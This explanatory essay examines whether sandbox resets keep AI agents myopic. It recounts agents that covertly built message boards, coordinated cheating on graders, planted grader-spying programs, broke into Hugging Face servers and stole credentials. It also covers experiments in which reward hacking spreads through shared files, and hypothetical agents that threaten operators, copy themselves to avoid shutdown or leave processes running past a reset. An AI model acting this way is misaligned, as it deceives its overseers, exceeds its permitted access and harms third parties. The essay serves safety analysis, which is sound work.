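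Persuasion fades over months, which is too slow to help much when an evaluator may grade the next run within the hour. The operator could give each run to a different evaluator, who sees the finished work and criteria written beforehand but not the agent's name. This keeps one evaluator's impression from carrying over directly, as long as the evaluators don't discuss the agent. Evaluators could still identify the agent if its work has a recognizable style, and whoever writes the next task still remembers the last one.

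A sensible operator would also not want to forget everything, because one that remembers the invented discount will check the next one rather than risk being fooled the same way again and again. Even in Cohen and colleagues' sealed room, the operator leaves at the end of an episode remembering what the agent did. The operator needs that memory to supervise the agent, but it also lets the agent's behavior in one episode affect the next.

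## Notes and habits left with other AI agents

Other AI agents can link one run to the next, as an operator's memory does. They may read what the first agent wrote, or run on a model whose training the first agent's behavior helped to shape.

An agent's influence on other agents can survive a reset in a shared store, such as a folder or database that later agents read. It can also survive in the context of agents that are still running (the text a model reads when generating its next words), or in the model's weights if training rewarded what the first agent did.

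Suppose the event-planning agent writes in its company's shared notes folder that the supplier gives a discount to anyone who mentions a rival's price. Deleting the agent's sandbox does not remove the note. Even if someone deletes the note itself, an agent that has already read it can still act on it. If the company trains its model on runs in which such notes helped, later agents will be more likely to write notes and look for them, even if this note has been deleted.

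| Place | What survives there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store (S) | The words themselves, for any agent with access | Wiping the store and any copies |
| Context of other running agents (C) | Whatever each agent has read | Ending those runs |
| Trained weights (W) | A habit, but usually not the words | Going back to weights saved before the training |

S, C and W are all parts of the outside state X, so a sandbox reset leaves them as they are.

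### The first note

All three contributed to a 2026 incident at OpenAI that ended with its agents breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online.

OpenAI's sandboxes generally got their software from an internal package service instead of downloading it from public websites. The service ran on OpenAI's own computers, many sandboxes shared one login to it, and resetting a sandbox did not change it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote a file there on April 20.

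On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a message in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them the login for fetching packages, so they didn't have to break into anything.

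The notes grew into a message board. By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the package service, partly by using information they had exchanged on the board. An internal team saw an agent using the board around that time. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the board again, but those on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The agents' traffic kept growing until the service failed late on July 4.

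OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, kept a copy of its storage, and had a new service running the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that this erased every message on the board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI could erase the messages because it ran the service, so the board was not a third-party system.

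### The board that came back

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names in the rebuilt package service. OpenAI says the agents ran on a research model it had trained while the first board existed. So the sandboxes were clean and the old messages were gone, but the model still reflected training in which some agents had used the first board.

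The agents may have recreated the board out of a habit stored in their weights, or they may have invented it again. Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. This agent noticed that it could create folders in the package service and that other agents were using the service too. About seven hours later, it decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Each step followed from what the agent could see, so a capable agent without such a habit might have done the same.

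Other agents had started a smaller board a few hours earlier by a different method, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. We would expect two separate inventions within a day if the habit were in the model's weights, but also if thousands of copies of a strong model shared one service and many had impossible tasks. OpenAI could test whether the habit is in the weights by running the same evaluation on a version of the model saved before May 12, but it has not published such a test.

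### What agents passed on in July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

When one agent found the others, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Six hours after the first message, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

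Most of the work on the board went into cheating. The agents mistakenly believed that a grader would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find information about the grader there.

The clearest case of one run inheriting another's notes came about ten hours after the main board began. A new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget found the board and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], learned from the file that one piece of code had already been checked, so it didn't check it again. It then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random,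 nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

PHASEONE[big] had a clean sandbox and the same task as PHASEONE10841, which is the situation a reset is supposed to create. But it didn't have to start from scratch, because it could read the file. The two runs also overlapped, so PHASEONE[big] could ask PHASEONE10841 questions.

Several agents left behind small programs that would report to the board when grading began. The agents couldn't watch the grading themselves, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer and the grading program started only afterwards. Early on July 11, one of these reports revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader, and later agents used this information. How many such reports got through is unclear. The investigators' search found 351 candidates, but they expect most of these to be false alarms.

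An agent that cared only about its own run would have had no reason to add diagnostics to a shared pool. One of them wrote, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." But the agent that first proposed the idea deleted its own reporting program minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the program might make it fail. Other agents believed that they had already ruined their chances, so they had little to lose by helping. One that agreed to end its run early for an experiment reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

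The agents' sandboxes also reset several times while they were working, and some agents apparently began to save backups of their notes on the board. An agent that does this copies part of L into S before the reset and can copy it back afterwards, so it can keep its notes even if the operator restores the sandbox perfectly.

At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the runs ended them. Activity then fell sharply, although all the messages were still on the board. The attack had produced little that helped with the grader, which explains some of the fall. But the fall also suggests that the work depended on agents that had the plans in their context, as well as on the messages.

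Nineteen agents had published cryptographic keys on the board by July 13, which let others check who had written a message. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and began publishing keys too. On July 19, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. A habit learned in training could have led them to search the service, but the keys they found were stored in the service, not in the model's weights.

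### How much the investigators could see

Most of what is known about the July board comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

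The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of words long, and left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had better evidence that they had the right records, because they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose record they had.

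*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism of these arrangements. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that groups like METR need OpenAI's goodwill to get any access.

The scale of the board and the handover between runs seem well supported, since the evidence includes stored messages as well as the agents' reasoning. The agents' motives are less certain because the investigators relied heavily on AI summaries for them. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so that part relies on OpenAI's own account.

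### What OpenAI could not wipe

Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data into public datasets on the site. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until July 20.

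That day, OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the package service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Later it cut off all access to the service from the research sandboxes. None of this affected what the agents had left with other organizations.

| What the agents left | Who held it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| First message board | OpenAI | OpenAI erased it when it rebuilt the service in early July |
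| Second message board | OpenAI | OpenAI disabled it on July 20 |
| Stolen Hugging Face credentials | Agents, the board and outside storage | Hugging Face had replaced at least two before OpenAI got in touch |
| A proposed change to Hugging Face's private code | Hugging Face | Closed without taking effect |
| Files in a stranger's account at a storage company | The storage company | OpenAI arranged to save copies and remove the public files |
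| Messages on a German wiki | The wiki | Moderators began deleting them in June |

OpenAI can delete its own copies of the private code and data, but Hugging Face has to trust OpenAI to find them all. The agents also sent some results through public text-sharing sites, where there may be copies that neither company knows about.

Agents' notes are much harder to clear when they are on someone else's site, and deleting them does little while agents that know their contents are still running. According to Nolan, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips for cheating on the tasks OpenAI had set. When the moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

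OpenAI could stop those runs, but the wiki's moderators could not. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors apparently linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. Outside researchers found the wiki edits by searching the web in late August. Two days after Nolan's article, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites.

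### How training can turn a note into a habit

If training rewards an agent for using a note, deleting the note later does not reverse the resulting change in the agent's weights. The July agents could not have read the erased messages, but they may have been more likely than other models to think of leaving messages themselves.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning that agents had written during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant over the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

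OpenAI believes the habit began with training in which its models work in teams by sending messages through an official tool. Agents in those tasks do better when they cooperate, and OpenAI thinks the models generalized from this to tasks without the tool. Some agents wrote notes into shared systems, often to aid their own memory or to test the system. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and began to collaborate. Training then reinforced the behavior when it helped.

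This is plausible, and it fits the note of May 12. But the review covered only one training run and had no comparison group. The model also became more capable during training, and a more capable agent might share more serious things without being more inclined to communicate. OpenAI could separate these explanations by training a similar model without the official team tool, or with a package service that agents can read but not write to.

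An operator can remove a habit from the weights by restoring a version saved before the habit formed, but this also discards all the useful training since then. The operator can also try to train the habit away, which may work only in the situations covered by that training. OpenAI withdrew the research model, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it.

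Developers often keep many saved versions of a model, so even shutting one down takes some searching. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving this family of models. They then found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29.

### A controlled test of how cheating spreads

The OpenAI incident can't tell us how the same agents would have behaved if they had never found the board. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made that comparison in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. (Preregistered means that Vaid fixed the design and the analysis in writing before each experiment.)

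Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the right answer for some input might be 12 when the test expects 13. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. An agent could also cheat by writing code that returned 13 for that input alone, which the instructions forbade. In some conditions, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, in which code was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

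Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the file was still empty and gave no example to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

The file of teammates' code is a shared store like OpenAI's package service. The weights never changed during the experiments, so something another agent left in a store can completely change the behavior of a fixed model. This makes it more believable that the July board drew in agents that would otherwise have kept to their tasks, though the cheating in Vaid's experiments was much less serious than breaking into a company.

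Labeling a cheat as wrong helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. In another, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In both experiments, the cheat was still in the file for agents to copy, and Vaid did not test whether deleting it would work better.

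Two of the experiments come close to testing a reset. In both, agents first worked on a problem with either an accepted cheat or an empty file in view, and the next problem came with an empty file. In one experiment, the same agent continued in the same conversation, while in the other, a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

| Who solved the second problem | Cheated, if the first problem came with an accepted cheat | Cheated, if the first problem came with an empty file |
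|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

Starting with a fresh agent removed most of the effect, and with 168 agents in each group, the remaining gap of 7 percentage points could easily be chance. This suggests that the habit was mostly in the agent's context, so resetting the agent removes most of it.

But in both experiments the cheat was gone from the file before the second problem began. If it had stayed, the fresh agent would have been in the same position as the agents in the main experiment, 94% of whom cheated. It may also make little difference whose work the cheat is, since 72 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt. An operator that restarts its agents but keeps their shared files may therefore see the same cheating again.

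None of the experiments reset a sandbox while leaving a shared store in place, or wiped a store to see what the agents would do next, so they don't measure how well either approach works. They also provide little evidence about most models, because about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

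A study by Google DeepMind suggests that a cheat can also start and spread without anyone planting it. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and shared every successful solution in a common library. After they had solved 37, one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

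About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and objected, but they couldn't remove the false solutions, and nobody was reading their complaints as they came in. An operator that checks its agents' shared files once a day would have found the false solutions far too late. Resetting the agents' sandboxes would have left the trick in the library for the next agents to find.

Vaid's experiments leave open whether a cheat that gets into a model's training data produces a lasting habit, because the weights were fixed in all of them. OpenAI's review of its training run suggests that such habits can last, but OpenAI has not shown how much of the July behavior came from training and how much from the agents' situation.

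## The argument that resets keep an agent myopic, premise by premise

OpenAI's agents could leave one another notes because they could reach a service that no sandbox reset affected. The most careful design for a myopic agent cuts off every such connection while the agent is working. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter named this design BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and revised it in 2021. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. But the design shows how much has to be true before an agent has no reason to care what happens after its episode.

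### A sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door, and a human operator sits in the room with it. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues (2021) propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside to block radio signals. They think a large company could afford it.

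The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. By the time the operator can do anything outside, the agent has received all its rewards for the episode, which are the only rewards it tries to maximize.

A causal diagram makes this more exact. It has an arrow from each thing to whatever that thing directly influences. Simplified, BoMAI's diagram contains two chains:

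agent's actions → room → this episode's rewards

agent's actions → room → outside world → next episode's room → next episode's rewards

An agent has a control incentive over something if influencing it is a way to raise the agent's own reward. Under the test used in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), an agent can have a control incentive over something only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent counts. In BoMAI's diagram, the path through the outside world leads only to the next episode's rewards, which the agent ignores, so it has no control incentive over the outside world.

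BoMAI never resets the outside world. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues allow the next episode's room to depend on an outside world that the last episode has changed, in ways as complicated as the world itself. The agent also uses its memory of every earlier episode to predict what will happen next. The design relies on the agent counting only rewards from the current episode, and on blocking every path by which the outside world could affect those rewards before the episode ends.

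### A reward that somebody could change later

Cohen and colleagues themselves point out a gap in this reasoning. When the door opens, the rewards are "set in silicon" rather than "set in stone", meaning that they are numbers in a computer's memory. The agent might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes those numbers. If the agent believes that its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing, it has a reason to care about the outside world.

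The agent can't learn from experience whether this belief is right. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, "my reward is what the operator enters" and "my reward is what the computer stores" predict the same past rewards.

Cohen and colleagues therefore build in a preference before the agent has any evidence. The agent chooses among world models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards. Each program has ℓ cells of memory to work with during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. In the 2019 version, a program's starting weight is proportional to

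β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1, so programs that need more memory during the episode start with less weight.

A program that models the reward as whatever the operator enters can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory is unrestricted. A program in which tampering affects the reward has to predict rewards during the episode, so it must work out what will happen outside using only the limited memory. If this takes 20 extra cells and β is 1/2, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. Evidence that fits both programs equally well does not change the ratio of their weights. The agent plans with only the most probable program, so the one in which tampering affects the reward has no influence as long as another outweighs it.

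The 2021 paper proves that if β is small enough, the agent will very probably end up permanently using world models in which nothing it causes outside can affect the current episode's reward. The proof assumes that any accurate model without this property needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world.

The evidence for this assumption is weak. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking, and found that successful programs for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks. But two walking tasks that were the same size by their measure used networks with widths of 400 and 1,600, so difficulty clearly also matters. None of the tasks involved tampering. They present the comparison as preliminary, mainly to show that researchers could test the assumption.

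Before the agent has settled on a good model, the argument that it is safe is only informal. The agent should quickly learn that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible but is far from a proof. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with good properties does not guarantee a well-behaved agent, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about what is useful.

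### The four premises

The argument for resets is much less formal. A commenter on *ejt's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests running a model in short, separate stretches. Submitting an answer would shut the model down "for cleanup", and running out of time would shut it down with a negative reward. The commenter expects this training to select against unwanted behavior.

Stated in full, the argument that resets keep an agent from looking beyond its episode has four premises:

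1. The agent weighs only the reward of the current episode.
2. No effect outside the sandbox can return in time to change that reward.
3. The next episode starts independently of what the agent did earlier.
4. Training does not favor effects that carry over from one episode to another.

The conclusion is that the agent has no incentive to shape what comes after the episode.

BoMAI satisfies only some of these premises, as does an agent in an ordinary sandbox.

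| Premise | BoMAI | An agent with outside access, in a sandbox that resets |
|---|---|---|
| Only current reward counts | True by design | Depends on what the model learned |
| Nothing returns in time | The sealed room ensures it, if nobody can alter stored rewards | False whenever a reply arrives before the operator fixes the score |
| The next episode is independent | False: the agent, the operator and the world all remember | True of L, false of X |
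| Training does not favor carry-over | Learning changes the agent's predictions, not its objective | Depends on the training method |

The argument that BoMAI is myopic does not require the next episode to be independent, so independence is not strictly necessary. Independence is still useful as a backup in case the agent does care about later episodes. The premise about training matters because an agent that starts out myopic may not stay myopic.

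A reset supports only the premise that episodes are independent, and only for the part of the world it restores. It doesn't change what the agent values, which depends on the model's weights, and it doesn't stop a supplier from answering an email the agent sent before the reset.

### Whether the agent counts only current reward

Cohen and colleagues could write their agent's objective as a sum over one episode, whereas developers of today's models have to train them and hope they learn a similar objective.

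Resets can make it harder to find out whether a model is myopic. Suppose a model would give up some reward today for more tomorrow. In a sandbox with no outside connections and a complete reset, no such trade is available, so the model does its task exactly as a myopic one would, even over a hundred test runs. The difference might show only when the operator gives the model an email account and it writes to a supplier who remembers their last conversation.

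Good behavior in a sealed sandbox is therefore poor evidence that an agent is myopic. A better test would give the agent a harmless way to help a later run by doing worse in its own, and check whether the agent takes it. Even this test would only show how the agent behaves when it notices that particular opportunity, and an agent that recognized the test might decline.

### Replies that arrive before the score

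Suppose the event-planning agent starts at 9:00, and the operator will score its work at noon, partly on the price it gets for food. Large orders get a discount, so at 9:10 the agent tells the supplier to expect 300 guests, although the right number is 80. The supplier replies at 10:30 with a lower price. At noon the operator gives the agent a high score and deletes the sandbox.

A perfectly myopic agent could still email a supplier something false to influence the price it quotes. The email changes the supplier's belief, which changes the quote, which changes a reward the agent counts, so the agent has a control incentive over that belief. Deleting the sandbox at noon doesn't remove the incentive, because the agent has already received the reward by then.

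More generally, if the agent causes an effect at time t, the effect takes d hours to come back, and the operator fixes the reward at time T, the effect can raise the reward only if

t + d < T.

In a three-hour run, the agent can benefit from an email that a supplier answers in 80 minutes, but not from a letter that takes two days. In the 24-hour sessions that Mistral allows, it could benefit from most emails and phone calls.

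T is when the operator finalizes the reward, which may be long after the agent stops. OpenAI's agents left behind programs to report on their grading, and a similar program might also try to change the score.

The operator often has a good reason to wait before scoring a plan. At noon it can judge only how the plan looks, so it can end up rewarding a bad plan that looks good. A month later it will know whether the food arrived and whether the hotel honored the reservation. But during that month, any outside effect can also come back and influence the score, so the agent has more reason to influence the outside world. BoMAI's operator never leaves the room to check anything before giving a reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent therefore has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only as far as the operator can tell.

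Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to remove such an incentive even when the path exists. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what we want from it and easy to manipulate it deliberately. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, and the supplier's beliefs might also qualify. Their method rewards an action as though the delicate part were in the state it would have reached under some default action. Here the operator would score the price the supplier would have offered after an ordinary, accurate email, so the lie about 300 guests would not increase the reward.

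It is hard to know what the supplier would have offered. Experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, so the method needs further assumptions or a simulation, and nobody has an accurate simulation of the supplier. The operator might approximate the supplier with a fixed price list, but this would also remove the reward for honest negotiation.

### Threats

An agent can also gain reward during an episode by threatening to cause harm after it ends. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI could demand a high reward by threatening damage outside the room. It would have no reason to call off the damage, because its reward does not depend on what happens outside after the episode. They don't consider this extremely dangerous, since BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can avert the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

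An agent with an email account does not depend on the operator in this way. It could schedule a damaging message for 1 p.m. and offer to cancel it if the operator gives it a full score at noon. The message would go out after the episode ends, but the threat would affect the reward during the episode. The operator could still refuse the demand, and would be wise to adopt that policy in advance. It would then have an hour to find the message, since deleting the sandbox might not stop it.

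### What the next run finds

The hotel reservation shows how the premise of independence fails. In the first run, the agent books 40 rooms. The operator resets the sandbox and starts a second run, in which the agent logs in to the hotel's website and finds the rooms still booked. Its task may now be much easier, or much harder if the rooms are for the wrong night.

For a truly myopic agent, this creates no new incentive, because the first run gets nothing when the second does well. It matters if the agent gives later episodes even a little weight. Let w be the weight it puts on the next run's reward, g the amount by which it can raise that reward, and c what this costs in the current run. The agent gains by helping the next run if

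w × g > c.

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to make a reservation that is worth 5 units to the next run. If it values the next run's reward at 30% of its own, the reservation is worth 1.5 units to it. That is more than the 1 unit it gives up, so it makes the reservation. It would not do so if it placed no value on the next run's reward, or if the reservation were worth nothing to the next run.

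An operator can therefore make up for some uncertainty about w by keeping g small. A reset makes g zero for anything the agent leaves in its files, but not for the reservation. Some training methods can raise w over time.

### Harm that leaves every premise true

Now suppose the agent emails the guest list, which includes guests' medical diets, to the wrong address. A stranger reads it, never replies and tells nobody.

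The agent's score does not change, and neither does anything it will observe in the next run, so training has no signal to act on. All four premises can be true here, along with the conclusion that the agent had no incentive to shape what came after the episode. But a stranger now knows private medical information about the guests, and nobody can undo that.

The premises concern only effects that come back to the agent as reward. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that removing an agent's incentive to control something does not stop the agent from affecting it. Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if that part of the world is what they call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a system that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with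 it or even use it as a mallet.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference between incentive and effect with an example. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 unit of reward and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary reward maximizer pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent trained with the paper's method takes the long way, because its training gives it no credit for having moved the person. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and doesn't try to get them out.

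The other experiment used a simulated recommendation service in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed the change without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Because the simulation assumes that seeing a topic increases interest in it, it can't be used to estimate how much real recommendations change people, but it shows that harm can continue after an agent has lost its incentive to cause it.

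Most state in third-party systems is easier to change unintentionally than a puzzle box is to open. An inbox receives whatever anyone sends, and a payment goes through whether or not the sender had a purpose. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove and is a matter of degree, so an operator would have to assess each system separately.

A myopic agent may also knowingly cause outside damage if this raises its current reward. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, so harm that the operator's score does not measure has no influence on its choice. Suppose emailing 400 hotels instead of 10 raises the agent's score by 0.01 on average, because one of the extra hotels may be slightly cheaper. The agent would send all 400 emails, even if each one takes someone two minutes to deal with and the extra 390 use up 13 hours of other people's time.

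Myopia can make this worse. A human event planner who expects to book with the same hotels next year has a selfish reason not to annoy them, but an agent that gives next year no weight lacks that reason. It may still behave considerately if it learned to, or if the operator penalizes complaints.

### What a short horizon is still worth

Defenders of myopic agents can accept all of this. They only have to claim that such an agent, even if it is harmful, lacks a motive for the most dangerous kind of plan, in which an agent works for weeks or years to gain power and keep it.

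*The shutdown problem* quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which expresses the concern that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. An advantage of myopia is that the agent has this reason only until it has delivered the coffee.

Suppose an agent will earn 10 units for finishing its task today, and there is a probability p that the operator will stop it before it finishes. For a cost of 1 unit, it can put a copy of itself on another company's server, which would finish the task and secure the reward. If it cares only about today, this is worthwhile when

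10p > 1,

so the chance of being stopped has to be above 10%. Now suppose a different agent expects 10 units a day for 1,000 days and would lose all of it if the operator stopped it. Copying itself is worthwhile for that agent when 10,000p > 1, which means that a chance above 0.01% is enough.

Most operators could keep the chance of interrupting a routine task below 10%, but very few could assure an agent that they would almost never shut it down, and they shouldn't want to. A short horizon therefore removes the motive to resist shutdown in many ordinary cases, but not when an interruption is likely, such as when the operator has noticed something wrong and most needs the shutdown to work.

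Cohen and colleagues also argue that operators can recover from BoMAI's mistakes. If it gives a convincing but wrong answer, the operators can discover the fault, come back better informed, and ask it for the best case against its next proposal. They can keep adjusting the procedure until it works, which they could not do with an agent that had seized power. The argument is reasonable if the operators do nothing irreversible with a wrong answer before they discover the fault. It is weaker for agents that act on the outside world themselves, because one mistaken episode may already have done permanent damage.

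The argument for myopia also assumes that the agent considers only current reward. Resetting the environment does not establish this, so anyone defending the argument needs another reason to believe it.

### Programs and successors that outlive the sandbox

An outside process is a program that keeps running on a machine outside the sandbox, such as a copy of an agent on another server. *The shutdown problem* mentions this kind of copying as a way digital agents might resist shutdown. But a myopic agent can also start an outside process for ordinary reasons.

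Suppose that at 9:15 the event-planning agent uses the operator's card to rent a small server. It starts a program there that checks hotel prices every minute and books a room whenever the price falls below 80 euros. By noon the program has booked some cheap rooms, and the agent gets a good score. The operator then deletes the sandbox.

The program keeps checking prices and may keep booking rooms. It runs on the server company's machine, so it belongs to X. The agent could have stopped it with one more tool call, but doing so would not have raised its score. At 0.50 euros an hour, the server costs 360 euros over 30 days, and the operator may first learn of it from a card statement. If the server's password was only in the sandbox, the operator can't log in to stop the program and has to ask the server company.

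The program might itself be an AI agent, following instructions that the first agent wrote. This second agent need not be myopic. If the first agent cares about nothing after noon, "keep looking for cheaper rooms" serves it just as well as "keep looking for cheaper rooms until noon", so it has no reason to add the time limit. Without that limit, the second agent could work towards the goal indefinitely.

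A myopic agent might leave something running for several other reasons:

- **Somebody pays for it now.** A booking company offers a 20% discount today if the agent leaves behind a program that recommends the company to future customers. The discount raises the current score, so the agent accepts. The booking company is the one with the long-term plan, and it could carry the plan out through a series of agents that each care only about their own day.
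- **The agent is unsure when the episode ends.** If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator will extend the run past noon, it gains a little on average by leaving the program on.
- **The agent wants to be certain that it shuts down.** An operator might try to enforce a deadline with a penalty for still running afterwards. If the agent's work can change its reward by at most G and the penalty is 100G, then an agent that is able to shut down reliably will accept at most a 1% chance of failing to. But an agent that doubts its own shutdown procedure could reduce the risk by starting a guard program elsewhere that checks whether it has really stopped.

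In the last case, the penalty meant to make the agent stop can also give it a reason to act on the world after its deadline. A small penalty makes a guard program less worthwhile, but also makes the deadline easier to ignore.

A myopic agent would not start an outside process that takes effort or resources and brings no reward before the operator finalizes the score. This rules out most long-term schemes that the agent would have to start for its own benefit. It does not rule out processes that bring enough reward within the episode to make up for what they take, and these can cause the same harm afterwards, whatever the agent's reason for starting them.

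BoMAI avoids the problem because it can't reach another machine from its room. If an agent needs outside servers, its operator can supply them from an account the operator controls and set that account to delete everything when the run ends. The servers then belong to L, so the reset covers them. This works only for servers the operator knows about. When Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package, it found a disposable one itself. An agent that rents its own server in the same way can leave a process running that no reset will stop.

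## How outside state carries reward between episodes, and what breaks the link

A program left running on a rented server affects later episodes whether or not anyone meant it to. Training could also teach an agent to seek such effects, though this seems unlikely at first because developers usually score each episode separately. If an agent leaves a note that helps the next run, only the next run gets a higher reward, so training should not reinforce writing the note, and should discourage it if it took effort.

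*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the idea that this reasoning can fail and presented the experiments that Carlsmith reports. It studies learners that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by making them easier to predict. An accuracy measure rewards both, though the site's owners wanted only the first.

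### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would raise the learner's score. They call it "revealed" to a learner that would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" from a learner that would not. They call it "pursued" if the learner behaves that way.

Suppose a supplier gives better prices to customers who were pleasant last time. If the supplier remembers the agent's operator, an incentive exists to be pleasant in one run to get better prices in the next. The incentive stays hidden if the training method never connects the agent's behavior with later prices. Even if training reveals the incentive, the agent may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't work out what the supplier likes.

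An operator who never sees the behavior can't tell whether the incentive is hidden from the agent or the agent is just not good enough yet to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues dealt with this by building games so simple that an agent would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

A reset that covers everything connecting two episodes removes the incentive. Myopic training only hides it, so a developer can accidentally reveal it by changing the training method while keeping the same scores.

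### A game against one's own last move

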